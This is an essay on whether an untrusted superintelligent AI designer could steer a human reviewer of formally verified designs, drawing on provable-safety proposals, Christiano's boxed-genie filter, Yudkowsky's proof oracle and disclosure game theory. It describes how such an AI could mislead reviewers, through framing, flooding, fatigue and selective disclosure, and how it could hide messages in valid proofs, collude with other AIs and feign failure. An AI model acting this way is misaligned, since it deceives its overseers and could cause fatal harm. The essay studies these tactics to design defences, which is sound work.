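# Whether a superintelligent designer could steer a human reviewer by influencing what gets verified

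## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves to the reviewer

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, chip or other device has a stated property. Someone writes the property and someone writes a proof of it, both in the same precise logical language, and a small program checks that every step of the proof follows the rules. A proof covers every input, provided its assumptions hold, whereas testing covers only the inputs that were tried.

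An AI that people have reason to distrust can hand over a design, such as an operating system, a drug pump or another AI's code, along with a machine-checked proof that the design meets stated requirements. People can run the checker, and if the proof passes, they don't have to take the AI's word for what it proved. But the requirements may still come from the AI, including which properties to prove, how to describe them, how much people should read and what to leave out. It is an open question whether a superintelligent AI could use that influence to get a harmful design past a careful human, and whether writing the requirements before consulting the AI would prevent this.

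The *designer* is the untrusted AI that produces a design and the proofs about it. The *reviewer* is the human who decides whether to accept the design. The *proof checker* is the small trusted program that tests whether a proof is valid. A *property* is a precise statement about a design that someone can prove or refute. The *specification* is the full set of properties that a design must provably have, with the assumptions behind them. *Adequacy* is whether a specification expresses what the people relying on it need it to express, and no proof checker tests for that.

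### Why the designer's motives drop out of the proof

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one can take brilliance or a great deal of computing, while checking it takes neither. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for controlling advanced AI by proof, gives the example of a checker for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python and whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A programmer can read the checker in an afternoon, and no one needs to read the proof itself.

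Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can validate an AI's proofs whatever the AI's goals are, since even a very intelligent system cannot prove a falsehood. Under their plan, AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. The idea descends from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Such software comes with a proof that it meets set requirements. The early proofs covered modest requirements such as type safety (a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the method to requirements such as never escaping and never inventing bioweapons. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes a more everyday version of the argument about today's language models. If they hallucinate nonsense in a proof, it does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

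This much seems right, and few other ways of supervising an AI offer anything as strong. But the proof checker must be free of bugs. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when people discuss new proofs in the Lean proof system, they now consider whether a language model could have exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, the core that does the checking. That problem is separate, and the reviewer faces a harder one when the checker works perfectly.

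Tegmark and Omohundro split the work into discovering algorithms, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They want AI to do nearly all of this. Humans would still write the specification, "but assisted by AGI to ensure that all desirable properties are fully specified" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks). This help is a problem because, elsewhere in the paper, they expect that AI will be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn that an adversary can easily manipulate beliefs and evidence. They give this as a reason to rely on proofs, but it is equally a reason to worry that an AI could manipulate the person it helps to write the specification.

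### World model, specification, verifier

A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), written by a larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the proposal in more detail. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides the guarantee, which is a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

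Imagine a hospital pump that infuses a painkiller. Its world model would describe how the drug level in the patient's blood follows from the movements of the motor, and perhaps what nurses do with the pump. The safety specification would require the level to stay below a toxic threshold, except with some tiny probability. The verifier would show that this pump, in that model, complies. Without a world model the guarantee shrinks to inputs and outputs: so many presses of the button, so many turns of the motor. (In the vocabulary above, the world model belongs to the specification's assumptions, and the proof checker is the piece of the verifier that tests a finished proof.)

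The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the safety specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to get. They rank ways of obtaining a specification from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. At level 5, AI synthesises the parts of the specification and humans audit them all. This ranks above hand-written rules for a few tractable properties, but the reviewer must still decide whether text written by an AI means the right thing. AI-written specifications are often inadequate even when nobody is trying to deceive.

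The whole route from what people want to a design in use runs as follows.

| Step | Does the proof checker cover it? |
|---|---|
| People decide what the device is for and which risks they accept | No |
| Someone describes the device's surroundings | No. A mistake here leaves the proof valid and the conclusion false |
| Someone turns the wishes into precise properties | No. Adequacy depends on this step |
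| The designer produces a design | Indirectly. A design that lacks a required property has no valid proof |
| The designer proves that the design has the properties | Yes, completely |
| Someone builds or installs the design | Only if the proof concerns the very thing they install |
| The reviewer reads the properties and accepts or refuses | No |

Keles similarly holds that definitions and models need outside review but proofs do not. Because a proof covers all cases, one mistake in a definition can invalidate it. Keles would like people to name the properties they verified instead of using the phrase "formally verified software."

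A reviewer can still have a lot to read after a proof has been machine-checked. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean's kernel checked them against an approved specification. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is far less to read than the full proof, about one line in 250, but at fifty lines a page it is still some 500 pages of dense logic. An AI agent produced the specifications under human guidance.

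### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

A theorem can differ greatly from its headline even when no one means to mislead. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for example, describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The introduction starts from the need for ways to prove that code is free of bugs, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that all 123 libraries are now free of bugs.

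The libraries already had fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds generated input to a library and watches for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, the verification project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of the 239 test entry points and any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

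That holds in a model where each program is a single-threaded static binary, meaning it does one thing at a time and carries all its code in one file. The program runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed memory budget, under a Linux that behaves as the model describes. OpenNET lists threading, dynamic linking (loading code from other files at run time) and misbehaving hardware as risks the proofs leave open.

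A function has no proof if none of the 239 entry points reaches it. The theorem also doesn't cover the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop, because that is different machine code. A program can satisfy the theorem and still silently return the wrong answer, unless an assertion catches the mistake. Claude also patched bugs as it went, so some of the proofs are about repaired code, which may not be installed on anyone's machine.

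The work is still impressive. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines and Keles at a billion, but no human needs to read them. Keles credits the announcement with stating its limitations, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove, which a designer determined to win acceptance would withhold.

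### Gaps that nobody chose

Critics of provable safety mostly object that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can specify the world in symbols. To prove that a strand of DNA will never harm anyone, one would need something like a faithful simulation of a human body over years, plus the data to start it from, and biologists are not close to having either. Defenders reply that engineers can design systems with verification in mind and prove narrower theorems, for instance that a DNA synthesiser cannot make the pathogens on a given list.

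Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee weakens in a known way, but it can weaken fast. With ε at one in a thousand and n at a thousand, the bound is about 37%. They also make the good point that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Finally, they argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because even if such models are possible, the AI may be the only party that has one.

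That dispute is about how much anyone can prove, and it would be the same if every AI were perfectly honest. An honest designer leaves gaps in a specification through ignorance, and most of them will not coincide with a deadly fault, whereas a steering designer has found the fault and works to keep the specification from covering it. This makes the formula above less reliable, because engineers can't apply an ε estimated from ordinary designs to a design that someone picked because the model is wrong about it. Steering can work even on a device so simple that an adequate specification would fit on one page.

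### Four ways to steer without a false proof

Suppose the pump from the earlier example has one fault. If a nurse changes the battery during an infusion, the pump loses its record of how much of the drug it has already delivered, and the patient can receive the full dose twice. The designer has discovered this fault, but the reviewer hasn't. All the proofs discussed below are valid.

In *framing*, the designer influences which properties get checked and what they are called. For example, the designer proposes the property that the pump never exceeds the maximum dose within one session, and labels it "overdose protection". The property is true, but a session is defined to end when the power goes off, so the property does not rule out an overdose across a power cycle.

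*Flooding with detail* means giving the reviewer more than anyone can read carefully. The designer supplies proofs of 4,000 properties, all true and most of them relevant, and puts the definition of a session in number 2,713. If the patient dies, the designer can show that it disclosed the definition.

*Exploiting fatigue* uses timing and repetition, so no single document has to be long. For example, the designer might submit forty small revisions over two weeks, each of which needs a signature. The first thirty-seven have no errors, but the thirty-eighth, which arrives late on a Friday, changes what counts as a session.

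*Selective disclosure* means showing only the true, checkable facts that favour acceptance. The reviewer asks about battery changes. The designer shows proofs that the alarm sounds, the motor stops and the settings survive. It could also prove that the dose can double, but leaves that out.

A real designer would presumably combine these tactics, but different tactics fail against different reviewers. A reviewer with unlimited time and attention would overcome flooding and fatigue, because the fatal definition of a session is in the papers. Attention helps less against framing, because the reviewer may read that definition and still not see why it matters. It doesn't help by itself against selective disclosure, because the fact is not in the papers. The reviewer has to think of the missing property, that the total dose stays under the maximum across a battery change, and demand a proof, which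 the designer cannot validly give for this pump.

Reviewers therefore have reason to take the choice of properties away from the designer. A *specification fixed in advance* is a set of required properties that people write and finalize before they consult the designer. Game theorists would call this a form of *commitment*, binding oneself to a decision rule before the other side acts. The rule here is to accept only designs that come with proofs of these properties. A *check drawn after submission* is a property that the reviewer's side picks at random for proof once the designer can no longer change the design. If the hospital had required, before any AI was involved, that the total dose over 24 hours stay under the limit whatever happens to the battery, the faulty pump could not have passed. But fixing the specification early would have locked in the omission if the hospital had forgotten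 about batteries.

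## Thought experiments about asking a hostile AI only for proofs of chosen theorems

People could take the choice of properties away from the designer by asking it to prove one theorem they chose themselves, running the proof checker, and deleting the proof unread. Writers on the forum LessWrong have argued about versions of this idea since 2010, mostly by imagining an AI far cleverer than its captors that wants to destroy them. They disagree about whether the arrangement is safe, and even more about whether it would be useful.

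### The genie and the filter

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano imagines a genie that hates humanity and is much cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined. It sits in a bottle and can speak only through a filter, which its owner can program. The owner's one hold over the genie is the choice, after each answer, to destroy it or release it into another world, from which it can't touch this one. The genie cares more about which of these happens than about ruining civilization. The owner can also conjure as many new genies as needed.

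Suppose the owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and programs the filter to let through only valid proofs. Christiano points out that a valid proof can still contain an encoded threat, or a trick that persuades the reader to give the genie more power, because a theorem has many valid proofs and a proof checker accepts them all. If a proof uses twenty lemmas that don't depend on each other, the genie can put them in any of 20! orders (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸), so the order alone can encode 61 bits, enough for seven characters of ordinary computer text. Variable names and unnecessary steps can encode far more.

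So Christiano has the filter report only whether a valid proof arrived. The genie then controls at most one bit, and the owner can think through both outcomes beforehand. The genie could otherwise also send information through the timing of its reply, so the filter accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes.

The owner now knows that a proof exists but doesn't have it. Christiano recovers it by asking many yes-or-no questions, each to a new genie. If the theorem has only three valid proofs, written in binary as 0101, 0110 and 11010, the owner first asks for a proof one symbol long, then two, then three, and the genies fail. The fourth genie gives the filter a proof of length four. The owner then asks for a four-symbol proof that starts with 0 (success), with 00 (failure, so the second symbol is 1), with 010 (success) and with 0100 (failure, so the last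 symbol is 1). The answer is 0101, which is the shortest proof and, among the shortest, the alphabetically first. Each successful genie could choose which qualifying proof to give the filter, but the filter discarded them all, so nobody would read a threat hidden in 11010.

That took eight questions for four symbols, which matches Christiano's figure of two questions per bit. A proof a trillion bits long would need two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at ten minutes each. He therefore mentions a faster method that needs about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours at the same pace. The owner first finds the shortest length by repeated halving, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. The owner then adds random constraints, such as requiring that a randomly chosen set of the proof's symbols contain an even number of ones. Each constraint rules out about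 half of the remaining proofs, and the owner uses another 40 or so questions to find how many constraints leave just one. The last genie may send its whole message, since only one message can get through. This method yields a random proof instead of the alphabetically first, but the genie still doesn't choose it.

A real case to compare with this came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it about a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that the new code proves exactly that statement, so the communities did not have to trust Alpöge's wording. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误*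 (2026), reports that the exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, or about half a trillion bits, and that one independent checker processed it in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Christiano's ten-minute filter is therefore realistic even for this theorem.

People did not treat Claude as a genie, though. Alpöge published the proof with all its arbitrary choices intact. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records checks he ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Nobody who suspected Claude of sabotage would rely on those checks alone, but dozens of other people compiled the code and reproduced the same proof file.

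### Why the genies might not compete

Christiano argued that the genies would be honest. A genie can't fake a success, because the filter accepts only actual proofs. It could fake a failure, but the owner destroys every genie that fails, so a genie that wants release above everything else will produce a proof whenever it can.

Some commenters doubted that anyone could build a filter that a far cleverer genie couldn't manipulate. One cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, but that commenter confused finding proofs with checking them. Gödel's theorem itself applies only to systems whose proofs a program can check correctly. A bug in the checker would be a real but ordinary software problem.

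A false "no" is a more serious problem, because the owner can't distinguish a genie that failed to find a proof from one that found it and kept quiet. Suppose that 0110 in the example above carries the harmful message. If the genie that should supply a proof starting with 010 stays silent, the owner destroys it, concludes that the third symbol must be 1, and ends up reading 0110, the proof the genies chose.

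In a comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt described how the genies could all settle on the alphabetically first proof that contains some pernicious message. They wouldn't need to talk to each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that each could work out what the others would do, since they are all in similar situations. They wouldn't need the same goals either. If one genie wants paperclips and another wants staples, nshepperd suggested, the hidden message could lead people to build an AI that makes some of each.

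Christiano replied that no genie gains by this, because the silent one is destroyed and nothing the survivors do later makes up for it. The commenter jimrandomh made the same point in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual loyalty to mutual betrayal. The genies are not in that dilemma if each puts avoiding punishment first and destroying the world second. Each then prefers to answer truthfully whatever the others do, and also prefers that they all answer truthfully.

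The argument is valid but rests on a strong assumption. As jimrandomh also said, real AIs are unlikely to have such preferences, even if people think they do. An AI that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment afterwards. Christiano noted a version of this danger in the post itself. His real-world genie is an AI that wants people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button, and it might accept punishment if it trusted a future AI to press the reward button many times. To rule this out, the AI would have to care only about which button was pressed first. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked why anyone who could reliably motivate an AI this way would need the elaborate questioning, since they could just ask for the shortest proof.

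Two other comments eventually changed Christiano's mind. In 2012 Wei Dai asked whether Christiano still believed in the scheme in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Wei Dai, 2012). In that post, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A powerful being gives control of the universe to one of them, depending on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd or even. Whichever AI gets control can make 10¹⁰ of the object it wants, or hand the universe to the other, which can make 10²⁰ of the object it wants. Before either knows the digit, both would like a deal that whichever gets control will hand it over, because a 50% chance of 10²⁰ is far better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. The problem is whether the winner should honour the deal once the digit is known, when it has nothing to gain from doing so.

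Christiano's argument fails if some rational agents would stay silent for the sake of the others. He assumed that a genie decides after it knows its own position, when silence can only hurt it. Wei Dai suggested that a genie might commit to cooperating before it has looked for a proof, when it doesn't know whether it will be the one that has to die for the others. A policy of silence could look good at that point. The commenters under the bargaining post didn't settle what the right decision is, and two of them ended up agreeing that they were confused. This is a problem for the scheme because its security depends on knowing what a superintelligent agent would decide in such a case.

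In the other comment, cousin_it worried about what a boxed AI believes about the outside world. It might infer from its own code that humans run many AIs in boxes, or that distant aliens have built an AI that could help it. It could then conspire with AIs it has never met, or act exactly when its owners are about to switch it off. The AI would be weighing more than its owner's rewards and punishments. Christiano added a similar example to his post, in which an AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back because it suspects that it is a simulation, and that someone will press the real button only if the simulated AI refrains.

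Christiano later commented, "This scheme doesn't work", and added a note to the post saying the same. He kept working on the underlying puzzle, and *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) credits him with some of the ideas for solving a variant of Wei Dai's problem. But a partial theory of how ideal agents bargain would not let anyone predict how a particular boxed AI will behave.

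### Correctness as the only freedom

The incentives failed, but their aim seems sound. In reply to Nesov, jimrandomh explained that the danger was true information that a hostile mind had selected from all the true information available, since the proof checker already stops false information. His remedy was "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness". If only one answer can satisfy the question, the genies can coordinate only on staying silent.

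Removing the AI's choice also makes sense for designs. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the pumps that meet a hospital's specification has a fatal fault. A hostile designer who picks the pump can raise the probability of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to 1. Drawing a pump at random prevents this, so any remaining fault is there by accident, as it would be with an honest engineer. Removing the choice doesn't help when almost every design that meets the specification is bad. Christiano gives the example that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity.

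The false "no" may also have a technical remedy. One commenter proposed making the genie prove that its proof is the shortest, and Christiano replied that such a proof would probably be far too long to check. Interactive proofs could avoid this problem. The checker asks the prover a series of questions that depend on random numbers the prover can't see in advance. The checker catches a lying prover with overwhelming probability, and needs far less computing power than the prover. In principle this works for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time, including showing that no shorter proof exists.

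Advocates of proof-only AI have suggested asking for the shortest, alphabetically first design that meets a specification and demanding an interactive proof of every "no". The AI could then no longer pass off silence as a "no", but it could still refuse to answer, and the extra proofs might be too hard even for a very advanced AI.

A designer can also steer people by not answering. If a hospital asks for a pump that meets a strict specification and gets nothing, it may try a looser one. A designer that could have met the strict one can keep failing until the hospital drops the requirement that matters, even though the hospital wrote every specification itself. The advocates propose deciding beforehand which question will follow each possible reply. If the hospital ranks ten specifications from strictest to loosest and commits to taking the first that succeeds, the designer can bring about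 at most eleven outcomes, including total failure. The hospital can inspect them all before it starts and remove any specification it would be unhappy to end up with.

### Yudkowsky's oracle and whether it would be useful

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at a similar device through a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding flaws in her plans. When Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, Bob says that it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits and fixes their timing. She proposes asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger, and Bob replies that the AI could use even that answer to steer the future towards another hostile AI.

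Finally, Alice has the AI output only proofs of theorems chosen in advance, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier turns each proof into a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

The policy question and the theorem both have one-bit answers, but the AI has less freedom in choosing its answer to the theorem. Nobody can check its answer to the policy question, so it may give either one. It can say "yes" to the theorem only if a proof exists, so it must say "no" when there is none and can influence the result only by withholding a true "yes".

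But Bob now calls the system useless, because knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would not save the world. Alice says the oracle could take mathematics beyond what humans could do in two hundred years. Bob answers that researchers at his institute, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want. They spend their time thinking up theorems, and he guesses that the oracle would have moved their field ahead by a week or a month.

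Alice then suggests that the oracle could propose theorems as well, for instance by presenting a design for a safe AI and proving something about it. This makes Bob very worried, because the AI would again have a rich channel for influencing what people build and could slip in a deadly decision-theory trick alongside a valid proof. This exchange contains most of the problem of steering through verification. The proofs are as valid as before, and all the added danger comes from letting the AI choose the theorems.

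In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei grant that people might be able to contain such an oracle, because they would know every kind of action it could take. But they question its usefulness, because nobody has stated a plan to save the world using a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. They add that humanity could not agree to build only this kind of AI forever.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem would save the world, he "would pivot there". The post tries to supply such a plan. An AI that only produces formal proofs would earn its owners $100 billion or more in fields such as finance and materials science. The money would fund a private or multinational intelligence agency, which would help enforce a ban on dangerous AI research. The AI would break widely used encryption and find unknown software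 flaws for the agency. A commenter objected that these were two plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with the money. The second is the hard one, and the post's author admits to having thought much less about the last stage.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes twenty uses, from encryption that quantum computers can't break to a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest. Commenters objected that hardly any of them can be stated formally. Its author replied that only two or three are practical with systems built before the singularity (the point at which AI progress is supposed to accelerate out of control), but that these are enough to refute the claim that a proof oracle would be no help at all.

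The list also assumes that the oracle translates informally worded problems into formal specifications. This makes the oracle far more useful but removes what made Alice's last version safe. If someone asks for a "harmless" chatbot, the oracle decides what "harmless" means and then proves that the chatbot meets that definition.

Critics of proof-only AI also argue that by the time people could write "this AI is aligned with human values" as a theorem, they would have done most of the work of aligning it. That seems right, but it concerns goals as large as saving the world. A hospital can write down that a pump must never exceed a dose, and Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show that narrow theorems about memory errors are worth having. The objection that proof-only AI is useless is therefore weaker for ordinary engineering, provided that people can choose the theorems themselves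 and have some way to get the design as well as confirmation that the theorem holds.

### Counting the bits

The arrangements can be compared by counting the distinct messages the designer can send. If it can choose among M messages, it controls at most log₂ M bits, because b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ possibilities. A yes-or-no answer has M = 2, so it gives the designer at most one bit.

Now let the designer choose which 10 of 1,000 candidate properties to put before the reviewer. The number of possible choices is

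1,000! / (10! × 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³,

and its base-2 logarithm is about 78. If the designer also chooses the order, each selection can appear in 10! (about 3.6 million) arrangements, which adds nearly 22 bits and brings the total to about 100.

| What the designer controls | Possible messages | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proof of one chosen theorem arrives | 2 | 1 |
| The second at which it arrives, within ten minutes | 600 | 9 |
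| Which 10 of 1,000 properties the reviewer sees | 2.6 × 10²³ | 78 |
| The same 10, in an order it chooses | 9.6 × 10²⁹ | 100 |
| Any selection from the 1,000, of any size | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| The order of 4,000 properties that it must show in full | 4,000! | 42,000 |
| A proof file the size of the one for the Riemann hypothesis | fewer than 2 to the power of half a trillion | half a trillion |

These limits hold at any level of intelligence. A cleverer designer will choose better among the M messages, but it can't send one that the protocol doesn't allow. Few other claims about a superintelligence are this safe, since most depend on guessing what it can't think of. However, M has to include everything that reaches the reviewer. Timing, error messages, power consumption and a refusal to answer all add to M, and repeated questions multiply it. If colluding genies could freely set eighty yes-or-no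 answers, those answers would carry 80 bits, slightly more than the choice of ten properties.

A small M also lets people examine every case in advance. With one bit, they can ask whether they would be content after a "yes" and after a "no". Examining 2.6 × 10²³ selections this way would take more than eight million years at a billion per second.

The number of bits doesn't limit the harm, because the harm depends on what the reviewer does with the message. Even a hundred bits can't hurt anyone if the reviewer never acts on them. But if the reviewer's rule is to install the pump in every hospital after a "yes", that one bit can kill thousands of people.

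The number of bits the designer controls limits how much its choice can increase an existing danger. Suppose the reviewer would wrongly accept the faulty pump after seeing one in a million of the possible sets of ten properties. If the set is drawn at random, the chance of disaster is one in a million. If the designer picks between two sets drawn at random, the chance at most doubles. In general, b bits of choice can multiply the probability by at most 2ᵇ. Twenty bits allow a factor of about a million, so the bound no longer rules out certain disaster. A designer that can freely choose the ten properties has 78 bits.

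## Game theory of who chooses what is checked

A designer that picks which ten of a thousand properties to show a reviewer has a lot of influence, but the reviewer knows who chose them and can discount what they see. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1980s, usually with a seller and a buyer. The seller knows the product, can't forge evidence, and wants the sale however bad the product is. A designer whose proofs must pass a proof checker is in a similar position.

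### Treating silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that a sceptical buyer can make a seller reveal everything. *Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) presents it as a guessing problem in which the reviewer estimates a design's quality and the designer wants the highest possible estimate. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 9, each value is equally likely, and the designer can prove the true value without giving anything up.

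A reviewer who gave silent designers the benefit of the doubt would assume they had a 5, the average. Designers with a 6 or better would then prove it. The remaining silent designers would have between 1 and 5, which averages 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would prove it too. The 3s would follow, then the 2s, until only designers with a 1 stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. The reviewer only has to assume the worst that fits what the designer has proved, and doesn't have to investigate.

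A hospital could use this on the pump with the battery fault. If the hospital thinks to ask about the total dose and gets no proof, it can conclude that the pump is dangerous.

Lipman shows that the argument is weaker when the reviewer can only accept or refuse. Suppose the reviewer wants a quality of at least 4 and the average is 5. They would accept a design they knew nothing about, so a designer whose design is a 9 gains nothing by proving it. One equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to depart from) is therefore for every designer to stay silent and the reviewer to accept every design, including the 1s. In another, the reviewer refuses anything unproved, and designers with good designs supply proofs. The reviewer therefore has to adopt scepticism as a policy, which is one reason commitment can be valuable.

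Unravelling also needs disclosure to be free and complete. If proofs are expensive, designers with mediocre designs won't pay for them, and the reviewer can no longer infer that a silent designer has one of the worst designs. Lipman also describes a 1985 model by Dye in which some senders have no evidence to show. Suppose half of all designers have no proof of their quality, through no fault of their own. The reviewer's best estimate after silence is then about 4.2, so designers who could prove a 1, 2, 3 or 4 stay silent, and the reviewer can't tell them from those who have no proof. AI designers can use the same excuse, since true statements can be very hard to prove.

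Some facts can't be proved. In Lipman's example, a person who puts $20 on the table proves that they have at least $20, but can't prove that they have no more hidden. Similarly, a designer can reveal a fault by naming it, but can't easily prove that it has named every fault it knows of.

A reviewer facing a superintelligence may not know what the designer could have disclosed, which is the most serious failure. Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, analyse a buyer who knows that a product's quality is either 2 or 3 but has never conceived of a feature that comes in versions *a* and *b*. With quality 2 and version *a*, the buyer does best to buy one unit, for a payoff of 14. If the seller proves the quality but leaves out the feature, the buyer takes two units, expecting a payoff of 16 but getting 8, and the seller's revenue doubles from $4 to $8. The buyer doesn't notice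 the omission, whereas one who knew about the feature would have treated the seller's silence about it as bad news.

When Li and Schipper ran the game with students in the United States and China, 46 of the 66 sellers in this position told the buyer about the feature, against their own interest. Relying on a hostile superintelligence to make the same mistake would be unwise.

The reviewer can sometimes guard against a harm without knowing its cause. A hospital that demands a limit on the total dose under every possible sequence of events must have thought of overdoses, but it doesn't need to know that a battery change could cause one. This works only if the mathematical description of possible events includes battery changes, and only for kinds of harm that someone at the hospital has imagined.

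### One number out of two

A reviewer may know exactly which properties matter but be unable to examine them all. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check one of two facts before granting or refusing a request. Such a tight limit can still be relevant when a proof checker can get through thousands of proofs, because the reviewer's own judgement is much scarcer.

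*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) later tested a version of this game in the laboratory. In that version, a design has two aspects, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, and it is good if they add up to at least 11. Of the 81 combinations, 36 are good and 45 are bad. The reviewer sees one number and accepts the design if that number reaches some threshold.

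If the reviewer picks the aspect at random and accepts at 6 or more, they make errors in 20 of 81 cases. Ten are false acceptances, such as a 9 paired with a 1, and ten are false rejections. If the designer chooses the aspect instead and shows the better one, a reviewer who keeps the threshold at 6 still makes 20 errors, but all are false acceptances, so the change would not be visible from the error rate alone.

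| Reviewer accepts at | Reviewer picks the aspect: false acceptances / false rejections | Designer shows its better aspect: false acceptances / false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 10 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| 7 or more | 6 / 15 | 12 / 3 |
| 8 or more | 3 / 21 | 6 / 10 |
| 9 | 1 / 28 | 2 / 21 |
| Never | 0 / 36 | 0 / 36 |

At each threshold, the designer's choice exactly doubles the false acceptances. A bad design can't have two aspects of 6 or more, because they would add up to at least 12. A reviewer who picks at random therefore sees the high number only half the time, while the designer shows it every time.

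But the reviewer can respond by raising the threshold to 7. That leaves 15 errors, 12 of them false acceptances, which is fewer than the reviewer could manage by picking at random. The designer's choice is informative because a designer that shows a 6 reveals that its other number is no higher.

Glazer and Rubinstein formalize the reason no rule can do better than 15 errors. A reviewer who checks only the first aspect can't tell the good design (9, 5) from the bad design (9, 1), and one who checks only the second can't tell (9, 5) from the bad design (2, 5). Whatever the reviewer does, the error probabilities for these three designs add up to at least 1. The 81 combinations contain 15 such trios that share no designs, so every rule makes at least 15 errors on average, even if it uses random choices or lets the designer make claims first.

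The analysis so far treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose instead that a false acceptance is *L* times as bad as a false rejection. Of the 17 designs whose better aspect is a 9, 15 are good and 2 are bad, so a reviewer who is shown a 9 should accept only if 2*L* is less than 15, or *L* is below 7.5. The limit is 2.75 after an 8 and about 1.17 after a 7.

If *L* is below 7, a reviewer who sets the right threshold still does better by letting the designer choose what is checked than by picking at random. Above 7, picking at random is slightly better. From 8 upwards, Glazer and Rubinstein's inequality implies that no rule based on a single check beats refusing every design. These figures depend on more than half of all designs being bad, and would be higher if bad designs were rarer. Still, buying a pump that kills patients is surely more than eight times as bad as failing to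 buy a good one.

Raising the threshold also works less well as the designer gets more aspects to choose from. About 21% of designs have a 9 to show with two aspects, and 69% do with ten. With fifty, 99.7% do, so a 9 is hardly evidence of anything. A reviewer who doesn't know how many aspects the designer could have shown can't tell how strong the evidence from a 9 is.

The reviewer can learn more from the same piece of evidence by agreeing on an order beforehand. Lipman describes a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller has several attributes, each good or bad, and can show only one. If the seller can show any good attribute, the buyer learns only that at least one is good. If both sides expect the seller to show the first good attribute on an agreed list, showing the fourth reveals that the first three are bad.

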